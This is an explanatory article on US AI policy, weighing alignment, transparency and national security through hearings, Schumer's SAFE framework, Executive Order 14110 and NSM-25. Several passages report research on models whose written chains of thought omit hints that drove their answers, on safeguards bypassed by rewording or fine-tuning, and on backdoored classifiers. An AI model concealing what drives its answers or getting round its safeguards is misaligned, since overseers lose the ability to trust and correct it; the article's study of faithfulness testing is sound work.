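# Alignment, transparency and national security as competing goals in AI policy

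## The three goals and where they conflict

Alignment, transparency and national security are three goals that governments pursue when they write rules for generative artificial intelligence, which is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Generative AI products run on models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on data. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers keep them private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models. Most of the policy disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose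 models at a given time.

A rule that serves one of the three goals can damage another, even though the goals sound compatible and politicians often list them together. For example, a company that publishes the result of a safety test informs attackers as well as voters.

### What each goal means

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act on the intentions and values it ought to serve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it similarly, in terms of intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work concentrates on behaviour. Neither definition specifies whose intentions count. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for an advertisement that turns away families with children. A model aligned with the user's intentions would write it, but one aligned with its developer's rules may refuse if those rules prohibit discriminatory text. A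 model aligned with society's values would probably also refuse in the United States, where housing law generally forbids such advertisements, but societies disagree with one another, so somebody has to choose whose values to follow. The word "alignment" can also describe a fault, as in the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

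Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a person can follow, why a system produced a particular output. Senator Chuck Schumer asked for it in his 2023 framework for AI legislation. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop held at Google, divides the methods into two classes. "Outer explainability" relates an output to the parts of the input that mattered for it, and "inner interpretability" relates it to the model's weights and internal structure. A chatbot will also explain its own answer on request, but these self-explanations are unreliable and often don't match what a mathematical analysis of the model shows about what influenced the answer.

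Transparency means disclosure, but the term is vague unless it is clear who discloses what to whom. A developer may disclose facts about a model, such as its training data or test results, to the public, to a regulator or only to customers. A government may disclose which models it tests, what it does with the results, and where its police and armed forces may use AI. It can also require companies to publish information while keeping its own rules for testing and using AI secret. Disclosure does not guarantee explanation, since researchers can download all the weights of an open-weight model and still be unable to say why it gave one answer and not another.

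National security covers three aims that officials often conflate, and all three appear in the Action Plan. The first is preventing dangerous misuse. LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the plan for recognising that the most powerful systems may soon pose new security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The second is staying ahead of rival states. The trade publication Breaking Defense read the plan as framing AI as a winner-take-all contest between great powers. The third is keeping the military and intelligence services free to act, which is why lawmakers write national-security exemptions, clauses that take military, intelligence or security uses out of a law's scope. These aims can conflict with one another even before alignment or transparency is considered. The Action Plan says open-weight models have "geostrategic value"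 because they could become global standards, but the free downloads that spread American influence also give criminals access to the models.

### The goals in pairs

Transparency and national security conflict because knowledge about a model can help people who want to misuse it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) assumes that every publication helps both attackers and defenders, and asks which side it helps more. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to have discovered it, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". The two goals support each other when the armed forces need to understand a model themselves. The Action Plan states that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and advanced AI difficult to use where lives are at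 stake. It recommends interpretability research led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe how the US military makes service members demonstrate their knowledge of a weapon before they may operate it, and how it qualifies whole ships and carrier groups in the same way. Service members can't qualify properly on an AI system if nobody can state its weaknesses, which is an argument for transparency. But the military can understand a model without the enemy understanding it too, so the argument supports disclosure only inside the government.

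Alignment and transparency conflict over the metrics developers use to train and check models, which only stand in for what developers really want. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares transparency in AI and in computer security, applies Goodhart's law, an adage from economics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If a developer publishes the exact questions it uses to test for honesty, anyone can train a model to pass them without making it honest. But if the developer withholds its metrics, outsiders get a badly incomplete picture of how the system works. Publishing the method but not the questions would avoid part of this problem.

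Disclosure supports alignment because outsiders can't check a developer's claim that its model follows certain values unless they can see those values and the test results. Which details to release is less obvious. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme for who should receive which safety information, but they acknowledge that alignment techniques fit badly into it. Such a technique reduces risk, which is a reason to share it with other developers, but it is also a capability, so there is a case for telling only the government.

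Alignment supports national security most plainly by preventing misuse. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions serves both goals. This protection is incomplete. Christodorescu and colleagues cite researchers who got answers to harmful requests by rewording them without changing their meaning, and others who found that further training for a new purpose can weaken a model's safeguards. Restrictions on misuse can also conflict with national security, because a military cyber unit may want the very help that the developer has trained the model to withhold or has forbidden in its usage policy, the contractual limits on what customers may do. Testing and correcting a model also takes time, and a government that believes it is in a race will be reluctant to wait.

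### The argument against security through obscurity

Computer scientists have argued for decades about whether secrecy protects a system. "Security through obscurity" is their disparaging name for the belief that hiding how something works is an adequate defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that an enemy should be able to steal a military communication system without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same point when he wrote that "the enemy knows the system being used."

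*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* grants that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but argues that relying on secrecy is a mistake. A determined attacker may find a flaw that nobody has written about, while secrecy keeps out the friendly researchers who would have reported it. Publishing the flaw puts pressure on the vendor to fix it and teaches other designers to avoid it. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", though the security expert Bruce Schneier has pointed out that this works only if people study the code and developers promptly fix the bugs that turn up.

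A researcher who finds a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately, giving it time to prepare a patch, and then publishing. Few people in the field conclude that researchers should publish everything immediately.

That bargain depends on being able to patch the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and critics had objected with arguments taken from computer security. They answered that software flaws are an unusually favourable case for openness. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw entirely and spreads by automatic update. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

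As with locks, many of the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are hard to fix. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research helps misuse more than it helps protect against it. Their argument considers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open science.

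When a developer runs a model on its own servers and someone finds a way round the safeguards, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the fix almost at once. A developer that has published the weights cannot recall them, and people who have downloaded the old version can keep it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes a precedent from the security field, in which organisations published datasets they believed to be anonymous, including Netflix viewing histories, until researchers showed that they could identify the people in them. Practice improved as a result, but the data stayed public. The case against obscurity is therefore strong for flaws in a model that its developer still controls, but it is a much weaker reason to release the weights of a model with a dangerous ability.

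### One test result, five audiences

Suppose a developer finds in testing that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Who should know about this?

If only the developer knows the result, it is least likely to leak, and engineers can strengthen the safeguards before release. Developers may also test more rigorously if they can keep the results private. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to hand over safety tests could deter some from testing thoroughly. But the developer has a commercial reason to release the model anyway, and the hospitals and banks whose networks are at risk would not be told about the result.

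A government agency can warn those hospitals and banks, and it can ask for further tests. Kolt and colleagues argue that an agency suited to receive the report needs the ability to keep secrets, the technical skill to understand the report, the authority and resources to act, and independence. They say governments have yet to develop this combination. They also suggest that developers might report dangerous capabilities to some agencies and not others. The choice matters because an agency that breaks into foreign networks as part of its work may see the result as an opportunity and prefer that nobody else hear of it. Sharing the report more widely would then help prevent misuse but limit the intelligence services' freedom to act.

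An outside auditor with a security clearance can judge whether the developer's test was sound and whether the agency's response fits the finding. The auditor may bring expertise that the agency lacks, but is also one more person through whom the result could leak. Because of the clearance, an auditor who thinks that both the company and the agency are wrong may have no lawful way to say so, and the public has to trust the auditor's verdict without seeing the grounds for it.

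Other developers could check their own models for the same ability and copy the safeguards that worked. Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocal system in which only developers that contribute reports receive them. The shared reports would cover risks and safeguards, while details of architecture and training would go only to the government. They would remove the reporting company's name where that protects its reputation, though they concede that readers may guess it from the tests described. A competitor can learn from even a careful report that the ability is within reach. If that competitor works in a rival state, the loss affects national security as well as trade.

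Publication reaches everyone who runs a network, including many whom no agency would have thought to warn, and it lets researchers, journalists and voters judge the decision to release the model. It also reaches attackers, and how much they gain depends on what is published. A bare statement that the model has the ability gives them little beyond a reason to seek access. The full test procedure would help them far more, especially those in the Goldilocks zone. If the weights were already public, even the bare statement would direct attackers to a tool that nobody can withdraw.

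Telling these audiences in stages, with the public last, follows the logic of coordinated disclosure. But secrecy about a software flaw ends when the patch is ready, and there is no equivalent endpoint for a model's ability to break into networks. Somebody has to decide when the public may know, and the people in the best position to decide may also have reasons to wait.

### What different groups want disclosed

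The public also consists of more than one audience. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra et al., 2026) reports a survey of 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers and policy experts, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Twenty of the end-users also took part in a focus group. Respondents rated the importance of 13 features, from source citations to independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used offered each one.

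End-users, policymakers and builders all put accuracy and the protection of personal data first when asked what matters in using AI, and all rated every feature as important. The average gap between importance and perceived availability was largest for end-users, at 35 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders. Only 28% of end-users thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

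Developers put much of their disclosure into technical documents that most ordinary users never see. Only 29% of end-users knew of or had used system cards, the reports that developers publish about their systems, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. A law that requires such reports may therefore inform specialists but not most users. End-users' needs also depended on the kind of question they were asking. The share who wanted to know what a system should not be used for rose from 12% for a low-stakes question to 44% for a question about health.

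The gap scores are rough. They subtract a yes-or-no answer from an importance rating, and they reflect what people noticed, which may differ from what developers provide. For example, 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits were available. The researchers also found most of the policymakers through personal contacts. The survey has a more basic limit on the conflict with national security, because Smith and colleagues asked how much people valued each kind of disclosure but not how much of it they would give up to keep a dangerous finding from attackers.

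## Congress asks for explainable AI, 2023 to 2024

Calls for computers to explain their decisions predate ChatGPT. In 2016 the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law with special rules for decisions that a company makes entirely by computer and that seriously affect a person, such as the refusal of a loan. The person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The preamble also mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but a preamble does not bind companies by itself. Lawyers argued for years about whether people could demand the reasons for their own case or only a general description of the system. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that they could demand an explanation of their own case.

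The Pentagon wanted explainable AI for its own use. DARPA, its research agency, drew up an Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to XAITK, a software toolkit that came out of the programme, the aim was to help end users understand, trust and manage AI systems.

The most accurate techniques were also the hardest to explain. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek from the programme's last year, illustrates this with a rough chart. It places deep learning, the family of methods behind today's chatbots, at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the other. Some of DARPA's teams built models with a readable structure. Others altered deep-learning models so that they learned more explainable features or generated explanations. Another approach was to experiment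 on an unaltered model and infer a simpler one that behaved in roughly the same way. This last method can produce a clear but wrong explanation, because it describes the simpler model, not the original.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. They preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. The effort of reading an explanation could also make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong.

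*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with explanations of what the helper was doing. The players began with "impressively wrong mental models" of the helper. Their understanding and results improved after the explanations, and the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) is more pessimistic about the field as a whole. It cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. It also notes that DARPA had end users in mind, while the methods have mostly helped developers debug their own software.

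The programme also produced an early case in which explanation could both help and harm security. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier, so that a hidden trigger makes it give the wrong answer. Turek describes a tool from Carnegie Mellon University that helped people detect this tampering better than the automated systems of 2020 could. The same work showed that an attacker does not need the exact trigger, so someone who did not plant the backdoor could exploit it, presumably by using the same tool.

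### The hearings of spring 2023

Military and civilian committees both began discussing explainable AI within months of ChatGPT's release, but they wanted different things from it. At a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 19 April 2023, the chairman, Joe Manchin, said that defence software had to be more trusted than commercial software, "meaning we understand the logic behind its algorithms", so that nobody could use it in unintended ways. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, agreed that trust depended on knowing what data went into a model and why it misbehaved. But according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposed putting AI into use and attacking it until its weak points showed. Such testing shows commanders where a model fails, which may be enough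 for many military purposes, but it does not explain why the model fails.

The witnesses disagreed about how long secrecy could protect American technology. Jason Matheny, the president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with large defence contracts, asked for a licensing system that would let the government stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain level of capability. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the defence technology company Shift5, thought that guarding models would only buy time, since the knowledge would get out eventually. Senator Mike Rounds said that pausing AI development, as a group of experts had just proposed, was riskier than continuing, because rivals would leap ahead.

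Rounds also complained about secrecy inside the government. A national commission on AI had written a classified annex with recommendations that he thought would help in fields such as health care. It was classified so highly that the chairmen of other committees often could not read it.

The Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May was about consumers and citizens. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened it by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and it answered that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights and had spoken about data privacy and discrimination by algorithms. Blumenthal called this "apparent reasoning" impressive. The answer was plausible, but it could not show him whether ChatGPT had actually chosen the themes for those reasons.

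Blumenthal's proposals did not depend on that kind of explanation. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), the hearing record, shows that he wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and label the systems with something like the nutrition labels on food. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the labels a great idea. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, also supported them but saw a technical obstacle. If a test question was already in a model's training data, a correct answer may show only that the model memorised it, so a label that reports accuracy means little unless scientists know what the training data contained. Marcus also told the senators that current systems were not transparent and that "even their makers don't entirely understand how they work". A nutrition label would help with transparency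 but would not help makers understand their systems.

### The SAFE Innovation Framework

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought these demands together in a speech on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a national-security think tank in Washington. He said he had spent months talking to more than 100 developers, executives, researchers and advocates. The "SAFE" in his SAFE Innovation Framework stood for security, accountability, protecting democratic foundations, and explainability. He put innovation above these four goals and called it the "north star".

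Schumer used "security" much more broadly than the Armed Services subcommittee did, to cover the country, American leadership and American workers. He wanted guardrails to keep foreign adversaries and criminal groups from using American advances. He also wanted Congress to help people whose jobs AI threatened, after being slow to help those who lost out from globalisation.

Schumer applied accountability mostly to companies, asking what would stop them from tracking children, exploiting people with addictions or money troubles, or encouraging racial bias in hiring. He also included credit and payment for writers, musicians and other owners of intellectual property.

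Of the SAFE framework's goals, protecting foundations came closest to alignment. According to the prepared text in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, AI could undermine democracy "if we don't program these algorithms to align with our values". Schumer's main examples were fabricated videos of candidates, chatbots that target millions of voters, and foreign interference in elections. He added that if America did not set the norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party might. He denied wanting to impose one viewpoint, but he did not say who would define "our values".

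Schumer called explainability perhaps the most important issue of all. He argued that users who get an unexpected answer should be able to ask where it came from and why the system chose it over other possible answers. He warned that without this, the country may be unable to achieve security, accountability or the protection of its foundations. He said that even experts often do not know why a model gives a particular answer. But he opposed forcing companies to reveal their algorithms, because ordinary users would not understand them and disclosure would expose valuable intellectual property, stifle innovation and "empower our adversaries". He wanted Congress to require companies to develop a system that tells users "in simple and understandable terms" why they got an answer and what it was based on, without revealing the inner workings.

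The claim that everything else depends on explainability is too strong. It fits accountability best, because a job applicant rejected by a computer can hardly contest the decision without knowing the reason. Even there, an investigator can detect racial bias by comparing how the system treats large groups of applicants, without explaining any single decision. The claim fits the other two goals poorly. A voter who sees a fabricated video needs to know that it is fabricated, and explaining how the model made it would not help. An explanation also would not stop a criminal from using a model to write malware.

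The proposed compromise has a different weakness. Schumer described two obstacles, company secrecy and ignorance of why AI systems give the answers they do, but offered a remedy only for secrecy. A company can publish a simple explanation and keep the details secret only if it knows why its system gave an answer. In the CSIS (2023) transcript of the speech as delivered, Schumer said that AI is "often a black box", and he left experts and companies to work out how to explain it.

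### Whether a simple explanation can be true

The compromise works reasonably well for systems simpler than a chatbot, as the European court case on the GDPR shows. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had scored her too low. The firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts that an expert for the Vienna court thought she needed far more information, including the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

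The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Schumer that ordinary people do not need the algorithm. Most could not follow it, so handing it over would not be enough. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It might, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The court also added a safeguard that Schumer had left out. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that claims a trade secret must show the protected material to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This lets an independent body compare the simple explanation with the real calculation.

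That comparison is possible because a credit score comes from a formula. A large language model's weights are not readable to a regulator in the way a formula is. Users can easily get the model's own account of its answer. Many recent models also write out a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. Models trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

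To test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask the question again and add that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early version of this experiment, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Some prompts attributed an answer to an authority, and others placed the correct answers in a pattern. These cues systematically influenced the models, which never mentioned them in their explanations.

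Newer models do better but still leave out a great deal. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which the rate at which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint was often below 20%. *Lie to Me* summarises another comparison, which found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison tested only one kind of hint, a user's opinion that the model could agree with.

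The hint experiments measure whether a model's stated reasoning mentions one particular influence, so the low rates do not mean that most stated reasoning is false. A model can easily use a short remark about a professor's opinion without writing anything down. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful" in this sense.

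Other experiments interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) sets out four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
- Insert a mistake into the reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the mistake should affect it.
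- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the reasoning did not matter.

The results varied between models and tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses the second test, inserting errors into the written reasoning and tracking what the model writes next. It finds that the role of the written reasoning depends on the task's difficulty, and that models sometimes bypass what they have written. This complicates a legal duty to explain, since the same model might meet it on some questions but not others.

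A regulator could more easily use a test similar to the European court's suggestion of varying the data. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes one. The tester reads which factors the model called decisive, changes them in the prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If a chatbot says it recommended a flat because of the low rent, the tester can double the rent and ask again. This catches a false reason but can miss a true one that the model never mentioned. *Position* also suggests using such tests to train more faithful models, but by Goodhart's law the tests would then become a less reliable measure of faithfulness.

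For Schumer's purposes, omission may be the more serious fault. *Lie to Me* reports research that distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability" and finds that a model can appear faithful while leaving key factors out of its reasoning. If a rejected applicant is told three true reasons but not a fourth, illegal one, the explanation is simple, but the applicant is worse off for believing it.

A company can also have access to a model's reasoning and choose not to show it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the raw chain of thought. It cited competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which meant not applying the training that makes answers presentable to that text.

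The commercial worry was distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the output of another and gains some of its ability cheaply. Written reasoning is especially good material for this. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it used text from its own reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models that then reasoned much better than before. If an American company publishes its model's raw reasoning for users, a Chinese rival can read it too, and officials who care about staying ahead of China will count that as a security loss.

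A summary is close to what Schumer asked for, because it is simple and keeps the inner workings private. But the summary may misstate the chain of thought, which may itself misstate what drove the answer. Even a full chain of thought may differ from the answer that follows it, a divergence that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies in open-weight models. The European solution would help detect errors in the summary, since a regulator could read the raw reasoning in confidence and compare the two, but it would not help determine whether that reasoning reflects what drove the answer.

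### From the Insight Forums to the roadmap

Schumer did not expect ordinary hearings to produce legislation fast enough, so he promised a series of AI Insight Forums at which experts would argue with one another in front of senators. His speech listed ten topics, including "transparency, explainability & alignment". Nine forums took place in autumn 2023. The corresponding one covered transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, but alignment was no longer in its title.

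More than 150 experts attended the Senate's AI forums. The first forum brought together the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia with union leaders, civil-rights groups and a few researchers, and the last was about national security. Before the forums began, senators received the first classified briefing on AI for the whole chamber.

Schumer and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, published their conclusions in May 2024. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the Senate roadmap, says the forums revealed both consensus and disagreement but seldom reports who argued for what. On risk, it records that participants had proposed several competing schemes, some of which would have regulated models by technical measures such as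 the amount of computation, and others by how people use them. The senators preferred to focus on what a system can do, in a way that "protects proprietary information".

Explainability survived in a much weaker form. The roadmap lists it among the research topics that should get federal funding, as part of a proposal to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI. It also says that where existing law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, an opaque system "may be unacceptable". In such areas, it says, regulators should be able to get the information they need to enforce the law, and Congress might place case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. It recommends that committees "explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary".

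The roadmap omits Schumer's original demand that any user should be able to learn why a system gave an answer. Its section headed "Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright" contains no recommendation about explaining answers. The section covers when companies should disclose that a product uses AI, what data they trained it on, and how to mark synthetic pictures and sound. Under the roadmap, any public transparency rules should "not inhibit innovation". In one respect the roadmap improved on the speech, because a duty that applies to credit or hiring decisions is easier to define and enforce than one that applies to every sentence a chatbot writes.

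The roadmap's national-security section leans towards secrecy. It asks committees to work out when the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems, and when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Department of Energy does with information about nuclear weapons. The roadmap praises the Pentagon for being open about its policy on autonomous weapons and suggests that Congress consider putting parts of that policy into law. But it does not discuss what would happen to the public's interest in an explanation of a decision if the government classified the model that made it.

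No general AI statute followed. The roadmap, which was not a bill, left most of the work to committees and mainly encouraged them to consider, explore or review issues. The four senators agreed more firmly on spending money than on imposing duties. One of them, Rounds, had argued a year earlier against slowing down, and Senator Dick Durbin had reminded the Judiciary hearing that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down".

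The technical problem probably mattered too. Congress could have required faithful explanations, but no developer knew how to guarantee them. A law that accepted plausible explanations would have required little more than what ChatGPT had already given Blumenthal. Meanwhile, President Biden had acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2024, ending Schumer's time as majority leader, and a later Congress tried again with the bills of 2026.

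## Reports to the government and secret uses, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to give their safety test results to the Commerce Department, which had to keep them confidential. The order left the armed forces' and intelligence agencies' own use of AI to separate rules, which were issued a year later in a National Security Memorandum. Officials could also see information about that use that was not available to the public.

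### What developers had to report

The reporting duty covered "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), developers had to disclose:

- training under way or planned, and the measures protecting it from sophisticated attackers
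- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the developer had done in response

Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report any results on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, help influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity.

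However, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out, the order did not require companies to test their models for safety. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon had nothing to report about that risk. This is the incentive against testing that Kolt and colleagues warned about. The order also gave Commerce no power to delay a release, and the Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that it was unclear what would happen if the department found a report inadequate. The government could therefore learn of a danger but had no new means of acting on it. This fell short of the aim of Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who wanted the government "to know AI systems are safe before they're released", according to Local 10's *AI companies will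 need to start reporting their safety tests* (2024).

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for the national defence and collect information from companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected that Congress had meant the act for supplying munitions in wartime. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo answered by pointing to other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), a critical account by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation.

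Commerce gave a fuller defence in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that arms manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether American models would be available, reliable and hard to sabotage. The government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. This reasoning combines all three senses of national security. The department wanted to know about dangerous abilities partly to guard against them and partly to find out which models the defence industry could use.

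The choice of law also restricted who could read the reports, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing information collected this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive". A thief could learn from a report where a company kept its weights and how it guarded them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, asked the department to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests.

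The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Nine months later, its *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) announced that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and computing clusters large enough to train them. The announcement did not name the companies or describe any result. Aaron Holmes had meanwhile filed a freedom of information request for everything that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others had submitted. His page for the request, *AI disclosures* (2024), lists it as awaiting a response and shows no released records. The public therefore knows what kinds of information the companies sent but cannot judge the quality of the tests.

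### Which models the threshold covered

As an interim threshold, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single arithmetic steps such as an addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, was well below the general threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Llama has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38% of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives the same figure for Llama. It estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 21% of the threshold, for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had impressed senators in 2023.

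Commerce conceded in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. But the reporting duty also applied to planned training, so it served as an early warning about the next generation of models rather than a check on existing ones. The design is weak because computing power measures a model's size, which is only a rough guide to danger. A developer would not have to report a model below the threshold to the government, even if it had a dangerous ability.

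The proposed rule would have required companies to tell Commerce each quarter about any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, which is little for firms of this size. But the number of models covered would have grown quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Commerce would probably have had to change the threshold, which the order allowed it to do.

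### Separate rules for the security agencies

The split between civilian and security uses of AI began under the first Trump administration. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" meant that the relevant personnel should understand the technology well enough, and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This principle required transparency only towards the people who build, use or inspect a system, and gave the public no right to information about it.

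In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on trustworthy AI in the federal government. It directed agencies to make their AI understandable, traceable and transparent, and to publish inventories of how they used it. It excluded defence and national-security systems, and referred the agencies using them to their own principles.

Biden kept the division between civilian and national-security uses of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which required civilian agencies to assess, test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to publish a list of their AI uses every year. National-security systems were again exempt. Executive Order 14110 had called for a separate memorandum on those systems, and the law firm Covington (2024) explains that the National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 met that requirement.

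The memorandum, usually called NSM-25, was meant to both speed up and restrain the use of AI. National security adviser Jake Sullivan called it the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in national security (Stars and Stripes, 2024). He argued that clear rules would help officials adopt the technology faster, because people who do not know what is allowed tend to hold back.

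The detailed restrictions are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional or other legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex, disability or religion
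- infer someone's emotional state from personal data, without a lawful and justified reason
- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack, without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI, without a sufficient warning to the reader
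- remove the human from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons

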